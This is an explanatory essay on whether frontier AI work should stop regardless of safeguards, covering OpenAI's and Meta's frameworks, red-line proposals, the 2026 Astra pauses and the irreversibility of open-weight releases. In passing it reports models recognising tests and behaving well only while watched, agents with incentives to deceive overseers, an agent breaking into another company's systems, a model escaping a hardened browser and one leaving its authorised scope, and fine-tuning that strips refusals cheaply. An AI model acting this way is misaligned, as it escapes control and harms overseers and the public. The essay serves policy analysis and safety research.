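# Irreversible harm and unverifiable safeguards as grounds for stopping AI development outright

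## The argument for stopping regardless of safeguards

Companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly handle dangerous capabilities through if-then commitments, as Karnofsky (2024) calls them in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protective measures Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary.

Some researchers and campaigners think work on the most dangerous abilities should stop regardless of the safeguards a developer offers. They argue that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it or a thief has copied it. They also argue that nobody can show the safeguards will hold against determined attackers, or against a model more capable than the people checking it, and that nobody can put an upper limit on the remaining risk of catastrophe.

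### What can stop, and at which stage

A present-day AI model is a file of numbers, called model weights, which are set by training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. A capability level is a stated degree of ability, such as being able to find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided, at which a rule takes effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the safety policies of twelve companies, nine of which define capability levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Meta's framework both call their highest level Critical, so the term is ambiguous without the company's name.

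A safeguard, which many sources call a "mitigation", is any measure meant to reduce the risk from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, guard the weights against theft and watch for misuse by customers. All of these can fail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and it can mean that good behaviour in a test is almost no evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. To argue that this risk is small enough, a developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

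A developer can stop work at any of four stages. It can stop training, so that the ability never arises or grows no further. It can finish training but keep its own staff from using the model. It can use the model in-house but give outsiders no access. Or it can withhold only the weights and sell access through its servers, which lets it see what customers ask and withdraw the model overnight. Publishing the weights for anyone to download, known as open-weight release, gives up that control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can then no longer monitor use, trace misuse to its source or send every user a fix. The release also cannot be reversed, whereas a developer that keeps its weights closed can still publish them later.

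Some grounds for stopping apply at earlier stages than others. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason not to publish them but not a reason against a model that stays on well-guarded servers. Theft is a worry as soon as the weights exist. A model that might deceive its testers or act against its developer is a danger during internal use, and perhaps during training. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

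### One rule in two wordings

Suppose a legislator fixes a level, call it C, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. One version of the rule might read:

> When a model reaches level C, its developer shall halt training and use of the model until it has secured the weights against theft by a foreign state, and until independent testers have tried for 3,000 hours, without success, to get a working attack out of it.

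Another might read:

> When a model reaches level C, its developer shall end training and use of the model. No safeguard is a ground for resuming.

Both rules halt work on the day a model reaches capability level C. The version with testers is a conditional stop, which halts work at a capability level until specified safeguards are in place, so the developer can resume work by putting them in place. The shorter version is an unconditional stop, which ends work at that level regardless of safeguards.

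The conditional wording also leaves people to argue over whether the safeguards are good enough, whereas under the unconditional wording the only question is whether the model has reached C. That gives the developer a strong incentive to find that it has not. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about "red lines", fixed thresholds that trigger a large response from developers or governments. One, formerly at a leading laboratory, called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another thought that the more concrete a line becomes, the less closely it tracks the underlying danger, and a third warned that drawing lines too early could handicap beneficial work. An unconditional stop has the strengths and weaknesses of a red line in extreme form. Because it ignores safeguards, a developer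 cannot get around it with a weak safety case, but it would also halt a model whose safeguards worked.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the case for the unconditional wording runs like this:

1. A system at level C could cause a catastrophe.
2. Some steps towards that catastrophe are irreversible: once they have happened, nobody can undo them at any feasible cost.
3. No available test can show that the safeguards on such a system hold.
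4. So nobody can defend an upper limit on the residual risk.
5. Nobody should take a risk of that kind for the benefits on offer.

Therefore work should stop at C, whatever safeguards the developer offers.

Premise 1 is empirical, but it depends on what counts as a "catastrophe". Karnofsky looks for abilities that carry a nontrivial likelihood of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion, and counts the damage only after society has had the chance to respond. If AI made fraud easy, for example, banks would spend more on detecting it, and much of the harm would be prevented. A high score on a test of ability does not establish the premise either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. With misuse, harm occurs only if somebody wants to use the ability,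 finds a target and gets past its defences. Anyone assessing the premise therefore has to consider the whole path from C to the catastrophe, and people can disagree about any part of it.

Premise 2 is also empirical, and it looks easy to establish for published weights. But an irreversible step need not cause irreversible harm. Releasing a harmless model is as irreversible as releasing a dangerous one, and nobody objects to it. Irreversibility makes errors about the other premises more serious. It also gives waiting an option value, which is the benefit of being able to learn more before making a choice that cannot be undone.

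Premise 3 holds that even a good test result would not settle whether a safeguard works. This is a stronger claim than that safeguards often fail. They do, and tests can show it. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But when the adversary is human, a good result is inconclusive because attackers search for the input that works, and a low failure rate on a sample of ordinary inputs is little evidence of what a determined search will find.

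Safeguards are harder to verify when the adversary is the model itself. Osogami (2025), in *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, argues that testing an advanced agent for existential risk in the real world could itself cause irreversible harm, while in an artificial setting the agent may recognise the test and behave harmlessly until it is over. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, raises the same problem of how to find out whether a system would try to escape human control without giving it the opportunity.

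Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3 alone, despite the "so". (Every probability is at most 1, so the missing limit is a defensible figure below 1.) Even if nobody can verify the safeguards, there might be other grounds for limiting the risk estimate, such as evidence that very few people want to cause the harm or that defenders would repair the flaws first. Premise 4 therefore also requires showing that such estimates are unavailable. Jackson and colleagues provide part of the support for this. Nuclear engineers list the ways a plant can fail, break each failure into smaller events, assign those events probabilities and combine them. This method assumes that the engineers can identify the failures beforehand, which Jackson and colleagues argue is not possible for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. A safety case does not solve this problem, because it is not meant to cover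 every risk or quantify likelihood. Still, Jackson and colleagues present these difficulties as open problems with a research programme attached, and do not prove that no limit can ever be found.

Premise 5 is a value judgement, and the conclusion depends on it. Someone could accept premises 1 to 4 and still continue development, because they think the benefits are worth an unknown risk or that a less careful rival would build the same technology anyway. For open weights alone, Tse and colleagues list benefits including independent scrutiny, safety research that needs direct access to the weights, defenders' ability to run a model on their own machines, and versions for languages that large companies neglect. Karnofsky counts the delay of beneficial uses among the downsides of any safeguard, and says the resulting bar is high.

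Karnofsky weighs the expected damage a safeguard prevents against the safeguard's drawbacks. Premise 4 removes the figure for expected damage, so premise 5 cannot rest on that comparison. Defenders of the argument must instead treat premise 5 as a rule for choosing when the comparison is impossible. As examples of such rules, Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as calling for "prohibition rather than managed mitigation". Laboratory results cannot settle whether an AI system at level C should be treated the same way, because a ban on a model that finds software flaws would give up many civilian uses, whereas landmines have none.

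### "Nobody can show it is safe" and "it is unsafe"

Premises 3 and 4, if true, show that people lack grounds for confidence in a system at C, but not that the system will do harm. Whether this lack of evidence is a reason to stop depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes an international debate on red lines that largely puts the burden on developers, who would have to show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a specified dangerous capability. A system at level C has the capability by definition, so its developers would be left to show that the safeguards hold.

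*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' views and not the OECD's, argues that developers probably cannot show that many systems built on current language models will stay within red lines. It gives two reasons. The first is that the models' inner workings are opaque, so nobody can make high-confidence statements about what a model will do. The second is that a proper analysis, if anyone could carry it out, would probably show the model crossing the line, because it has learned by imitating people and people do unsafe things. Unlike the first reason, which concerns proof, the second is a claim that the system is unsafe, and it needs evidence of its own.

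The essay also compares AI with nuclear power, where an operator must prove that the probability of failure is extremely low before starting up a plant, even if nobody yet knows how to build one that safe. The comparison reasonably supports putting the burden of proof on the developer. It is weaker support for an unconditional stop, because an operator who provides the proof is allowed to run the plant.

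### Unverifiable today, or unverifiable in principle

The word "available" limits premise 3 to a particular time. If researchers only lack a good enough test at present, the argument supports a stop that better evidence could lift, but if no test could ever be good enough, it supports a stop with no foreseeable end. Both stops are unconditional for the developer, since no safeguard it offers will allow work to resume. They differ in what rule-makers should do when the science improves.

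The best-known call for a stop would allow the ban to be lifted under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch in October 2025, with signatories ranging from Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to the political strategist Steve Bannon. No company could meet those conditions by adding a safeguard, and even evidence of safety would not be enough, because the public could still object.

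What might count as better evidence? Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, collects candidates for the conditions under which states could relax a limit on AI development:

- A council of experts might agree that the risk has fallen far enough.
- Researchers might extract the algorithm that a model has learned from its weights and prove mathematically that it meets a safety requirement.
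- They might account for a model's outputs through an exhaustive list of the concepts it computes with.
- Or a capable system might survive a long attack by motivated testers.

The 3,000 hours in the invented rule come from a real trial of that last kind, which Finke describes. No tester got harmful output on all ten test cases, but once the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Finke treats none of the candidates as sufficient alone, and notes that many developers regard provably safe AI as intractable. The list therefore supports "not today". It is weaker evidence against "never", because it sets out research to be done rather than results.

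Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, come closer to claiming that safety cannot be verified even in principle. They argue that an agent that plans over long horizons far more effectively than people do has an incentive to deceive humans and thwart their control, that testing is unlikely to uncover this, and that developers therefore "should not be permitted to build" sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Better tests would not obviously help, because a more capable agent may also be better at recognising when it is being tested. But this problem applies to tests of behaviour. A proof about the weights, or a reliable way of reading them, would be a different kind of evidence, and anyone who wants a stop with no foreseeable end has to argue that neither is achievable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by over 100 experts,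 makes a much weaker claim, that it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems.

Finke also notes that a stop with no exit may continue after the danger has passed. The parties could still end such an agreement by unanimous consent under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, so "no foreseeable end" need not mean permanent. Finke adds that a limit on computing power is only a proxy for danger and needs a way to be loosened, whereas a limit on a capability such as autonomous cyberattacks might capture the danger directly and need no exit. However, nobody has defined such a capability limit in a way that holds up against people trying to get round it.

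### What a judge has to settle

Someone deciding whether a capability level warrants an unconditional stop therefore has to answer eight questions. For the questions about recall, theft, testing and limits on risk, they also have to ask whether the answer holds only for now and which stage of the work it applies to.

1. Does the rule really leave the developer no safeguard that would satisfy it?
2. Can anyone undo a release of the weights?
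3. Can a developer prevent the theft of weights, or undo it?
4. How much should irreversibility count in the decision?
5. Can anyone show that the safeguards hold against human attackers?
6. Can anyone show that they hold against a model more capable than its overseers?
7. Can anyone defend an upper limit on the residual risk?
8. What would the stop cost, and what would it achieve if others carried on?

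## Telling an unconditional stop from a conditional one in existing rules

The text of a rule usually shows whether the stop it imposes is conditional. However stern the wording, the stop is conditional if the developer could resume work by adding safeguards. It is unconditional if resuming would require something else, such as a vote by governments or a scientific consensus, or if the rule never allows work to resume.

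A rule's definition of the models it covers can make a stop conditional, even if the sentence that orders the stop states no condition. Suppose the invented rule for level C, at which a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided, applied only to models that can do so "despite the developer's controls". The rule would contain no "until" and no list of safeguards, but a developer could still satisfy it by improving its controls, because the model would then no longer count as level C.

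### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework and promises in both to stop development at the highest level. In the earlier version, adopted in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), the company rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It planned to run the same tests on each model without and with safeguards, to get a pre-mitigation and a post-mitigation score. Only models with a post-mitigation score of "high" or below could be "developed further".

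The word "post-mitigation" makes this a conditional stop. Suppose a model scores "critical" for cybersecurity without safeguards, and OpenAI then trains it to refuse most requests for attacks, so that it scores "high" on the same tests. Development can continue, although the model still has the same abilities. OpenAI did match its protection against theft to the pre-mitigation score, which this training doesn't change.

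Under one of OpenAI's 2023 definitions, a model could count as critical for autonomy if it could copy itself out of the company's computers "under current prevailing security". OpenAI could then move the model back below that threshold by improving the company's security, without changing the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For a model that reaches Critical in any of these areas, the framework's table requires OpenAI to "halt further development", but only until it has "specified safeguards", so the stop is conditional. Going by the table alone, OpenAI could resume once it had written down what adequate safeguards would be. Elsewhere, the framework sets a higher bar by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development,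 whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

OpenAI also changed the cybersecurity threshold between the two versions. In 2023 a model could reach "critical" by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In 2025 it only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". An alternative test, carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, stayed the same. A model can meet the 2025 wording sooner, so anyone comparing two stops has to compare what triggers each stop as well as what would end it.

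These texts show that OpenAI already accepts much of the case for an unconditional stop. It tracks an area only if the severe harm there would be felt at once or could not feasibly be remedied. In its entry on Critical self-improvement, it warns that progress could become so fast that its "current oversight practices are insufficient" to identify and mitigate new risks. In each case it requires better safeguards before going on. OpenAI and the advocates of an unconditional stop can therefore agree about whether the harm is irreversible, but they disagree about whether anyone can show that the better safeguards work, and about what to do if nobody can.

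A conditional stop also depends on who decides that its condition is met. OpenAI itself decides when a stop on its development ends. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

### Meta's "Stop development"

The company rule that sounds most like an unconditional stop is in version 1.1 of the framework that Meta adopted in February 2025 (Meta, 2025). Its entry for the Critical level begins "Stop development", but there are several ways out of the stop.

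Meta's definition of a Critical model limits when the stop applies. A model is Critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a described route to catastrophe such as an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network, and if the risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context". If Meta can make a model safe enough for its planned use, the model is not Critical. The stop is also temporary, because the end of the same table commits Meta not to develop the model further "until such a time as adequate mitigations have been identified".

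Meta could also resume without any new safeguard. When a model appears to enable a threat scenario, the company pauses and looks for other barriers to the catastrophe. A model might plan every step of an attack, but the attackers might still be unable to obtain the equipment they needed. Meta would then add the new scenario to its framework, repeat the assessment and perhaps assign the model a lower risk level. This is a sensible way to avoid halting harmless work, but it makes the rule even less like the unconditional stop its heading suggests.

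In 2026 Meta replaced the heading "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations" in version 2 of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Both versions make stopping conditional, and version 2 is stricter in some respects, although the new heading looks like a retreat. Version 1.1 required only that Meta had "identified" adequate mitigations, whereas version 2 requires safeguards that Meta has "defined, implemented and validated". Meta also added loss of control over a model as a risk area, and it now counts a model as Critical if continued development alone could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, a lower bar than "uniquely enable".

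One clause in version 2 comes close to the argument for stopping regardless of safeguards. Among the risks that make a model Critical, Meta includes new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it cannot adequately characterise or "bound with current methods". It adds that the security such a model needs, including tight limits on who can access the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", since development involves many staff working with the model. Meta will nevertheless continue development once its risk assessments are complete and validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

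It is hard to see how Meta could validate a safeguard against a risk that it cannot bound. A model is moderate if it "could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario", so showing that safeguards have achieved this means setting an upper limit on the risk. On a strict reading, the clause keeps the model on hold until somebody finds a way to set that limit. But a looser reading is possible. Meta's table allows development when catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", which it does not define, and Meta concedes in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. Meta might therefore validate safeguards against the scenarios on its list and proceed, even though the risk from unlisted ones would be as uncertain as before. On either reading, the stop is conditional because a safeguard can end it.

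### Commitments, red lines and a draft treaty

Meta wrote version 1.1 to follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies signed around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below them. Despite the words "at all", the promise to stop is conditional, because a company can carry on if it believes its mitigations keep the risk below thresholds it set itself.

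The red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing in March 2024 are harder to classify. The signatories, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, held that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. They listed no safeguards or other conditions that would lift this limit, so it reads as unconditional. But the limit applies to what a system can do, and a system can include its safeguards. If a model could carry out such an attack but its monitors would reliably cut it off, it would cross the line when tested alone but not when tested as part of the whole product. The same scientists also held that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. That line is explicitly conditional, since a person can give permission.

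A similar ambiguity could carry over into any treaty. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Its signatories left governments to decide what the lines would be, so the call is neither a conditional nor an unconditional stop. Governments could fully meet it with a treaty that contains only conditional stops.

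The clearest unconditional stop in this group is the international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, drafted in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train a model, track AI chips to enforce the cap, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. No safeguard would entitle a company to exceed the cap. The researchers intend the halt to last only until development can proceed without the risks they fear, but no developer could end it alone.

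MIRI's draft also ties the stop to computing power rather than to a capability level. Inspectors can then count the computation instead of arguing over whether a model has reached C. But the cap would stop some harmless models, and it would need adjusting as developers learned to get more capability from the same computation.

### What stopped when a model reached Critical

OpenAI was the first company to put a halt-at-Critical rule to a public test, with its model GPT-6 Astra. It described what it did in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). The record refers several times to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success.

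| Date in 2026 | Stopped or held back | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls | Astra work that met them, with added monitoring |
| 18 August: OpenAI discloses the pauses | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run; many Astra workloads | Smaller-scale training and evaluations; some Astra training |
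| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which OpenAI restarted |
| 1 September: OpenAI designates Astra Critical | Broad access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | Preparation for release |
| 3 September | The same restricted access | Rollout of Astra |

OpenAI says it never stopped all work on Astra, but halted some kinds of training and held back individual workloads until it had moved them to more secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which broke the news on 7 August, reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt". A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company still intended to release the model eventually.

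Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on when the rule applied. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had not concluded that Astra had, so it could fairly say that it acted before it had to. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, after it had restarted the large run, and declared in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never classed Astra as Critical while regarding its safeguards as inadequate. A company that controls the timing of both judgements can always avoid that overlap, in good faith or otherwise.

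It is also unclear how much of the slowdown was due to the framework. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to that incident, in which Astra had no part. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quoted the company telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also reported that OpenAI had determined Astra to be Critical by then, whereas the company wrote in its own post that day only that Astra "may meet" that threshold. The episode is good evidence that a company will delay expensive work for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that a written threshold caused the delay.

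Astra seems to meet the invented rule's description of level C. According to OpenAI, it can find new flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human guidance, given suitable tools and access. In one test it escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The conditional version of the rule would have required OpenAI to stop all training and use of the model until it had met the terms on theft and testing. The unconditional version would have required OpenAI to end the work regardless of the evidence it offered for its safeguards, such as Astra's refusal of 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests.

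OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework so that it covers safeguards during training as well as at release. Two weeks later it still judged Astra under the April 2025 version, and its November proposals for shared limits announced no finished revision. A company can rewrite its own rules for when to stop, as Anthropic, a rival developer, did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause from its policy.

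### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI began a broader pause than the one in August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the company had "paused training and evaluation of our most capable models" to do safety and security work. Like the August pause, this one was conditional. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

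On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had called the previous Astra model its most aligned to date, partly because it was far more likely than its own predecessor to stay within scope, but that record evidently did not guarantee the same behaviour in the next model.

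Shelving a release is different from ending development, and a decision about one model doesn't set a rule for others. An unconditional stop would have committed OpenAI to rejecting any model of the same ability, even one that passed every test. In fact, the company is still free to release such a model.

### A shared ceiling

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that would also bind its competitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already argued for slower scaling in an essay of 6 September, three days after the Astra rollout. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards across the industry.

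Pachocki made the idea more specific on 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to commit to common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the use of software to check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He would define the limits by perplexity and other measurements.

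Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage it has not seen in training and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*ᵢ at step *i*, then over *N* steps

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ).

The last term, log *p*ₙ, is for step *N*. Lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, these values correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. He expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, a probability of roughly 50%, but does not know what they will be.

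This last admission is a large part of the case for his ceiling. A rule like OpenAI's framework requires somebody to name the dangerous ability in advance and build a test for it. A ceiling on perplexity would apply before anyone knew which ability was coming. MIRI's cap on computing power would too, but a perplexity ceiling would also reflect improvements in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right metric for pacing development but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

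But a developer could make a model far more capable without approaching the ceiling. Pachocki points out that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increased capabilities without lowering perplexity. Labs also use different test sets, and the figures he published come from OpenAI's internal code, so for now competitors can't measure their models on the same scale. Any working limit would have to rely heavily on the "other measurements".

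Pachocki's ceiling is a conditional stop because a new safeguard, a better monitoring method, would lift it and allow development to continue. The condition is still much firmer than "sufficiently minimize", because the industry would name the milestone beforehand and no single lab could get past it by declaring its existing safeguards adequate. Until someone built the new monitor, the ceiling would restrict developers in practice almost as much as an unconditional stop.

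Altman and Brockman's post contains two principles that need to be classified separately. The first, that progress past each capability threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", is conditional. The second is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Their reason for these limits is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This would support an unconditional stop because, if it is right, proof of alignment is not enough to justify building the system.

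The post does not draw the unconditional conclusion, however, because its limits can rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and human capabilities grow. In Altman's summary, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits "can increase over time" and society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Better safeguards would therefore help to raise the limit, but public consent and more capable humans might be needed as well. That makes this principle a mixed case, closer to the Future of Life Institute's demand for scientific consensus and public buy-in than to anything in the company frameworks. The post's stated preference to "never build superintelligence" rather than surrender humanity's control over its own future rules out only development that would surrender that control,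 and leaves open whether a safe way exists.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, the education writer Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That goes too far, since a limit that held until somebody invented a better monitor could last for years. But his suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit or a body to decide when a developer may pass it.

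## Whether a release of model weights can be undone

OpenAI was able to withhold GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from most customers because it kept the weights on its own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer restrict access to the model's abilities in this way.

### What a developer gives up on release

Suppose a developer publishes a model at level C and learns ten days later that a criminal group is using it to break into hospitals. The developer can delete the download page, but other sites and private disks already hold copies that work as well as the original. The developer can't see what the group is asking for, because the model runs on the group's own machines, and can't ban the group, which has no account. It can publish a corrected version, but the group won't install it. A government could order hosting sites to remove the file, which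 would put off casual users, but the group needs only the copy it has. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes releasing such a model as creating "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The developer also cannot rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and this can remove the refusals. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual word for a model stripped of its refusals, finds more than 8,000 models. When AISI tested recent open models on cyberattack tasks, the models' safeguards barely interfered.

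A newly discovered jailbreak also stays useful for longer once a model's weights have been released. The security firm Mindgard took a week to get Kimi 2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back. Even a quick fix would have reached only the copies whose owners chose to update them.

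A company that keeps its weights closed and sells access through its servers can stop future misuse more easily than one that has released them. When Anthropic found that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It couldn't take back anything those users had already obtained, and harm already done is as final as with an open model. How much harm a developer prevents by withdrawing a model therefore depends on how soon it notices the misuse.

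### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Because nobody can recall a published model, researchers have tried to build safeguards into the weights themselves. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if an attacker needs a lot of further training to undo it. They usually measure this by the number of training steps required. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

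*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced what it described as the first method to withstand rigorous attacks. Qi and colleagues retested the method later that year, and another team did so in 2025. Both found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous material still withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

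O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning the material at all. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing two or more terms from a list, which removed between 8% and 10% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

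The filtered models answered a public set of questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous knowledge. On a version that prevented them from comparing the possible answers, they did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

The team then attacked its own models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models whose safeguards were added after the original training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its input, and none of the defences withstood an attack that combined such information with further training.

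O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". An attacker with the skill and equipment to run a hundred steps can run thousands more for very little extra money. They expect finding good training material to be harder, since the test questions and documents they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. The filter may therefore stop an amateur with a rented computer and no knowledge of biology, but it offers much less protection against a group that includes a biologist.

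In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. They also trained protein language models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and developers usually release them openly.

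Filtering worked moderately well, and its effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, using at most about $80 of computing time for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be harder to undo on a much larger model, but the cost starts very low. The attacker could also find the data more easily, because protein sequences are available in public databases.

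Two other results from 2026 cast further doubt on safeguards for released weights. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and argue that their apparent resistance to tampering may not come from the missing knowledge. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised the success rate of attacks on specially protected open models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the test.

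Filtering is also unlikely to do much about level C. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Finding software flaws probably depends on general skill at reading and writing code, which appears throughout the training data and which developers want their models to have. A filter strict enough to remove that skill would also make the model bad at programming.

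### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

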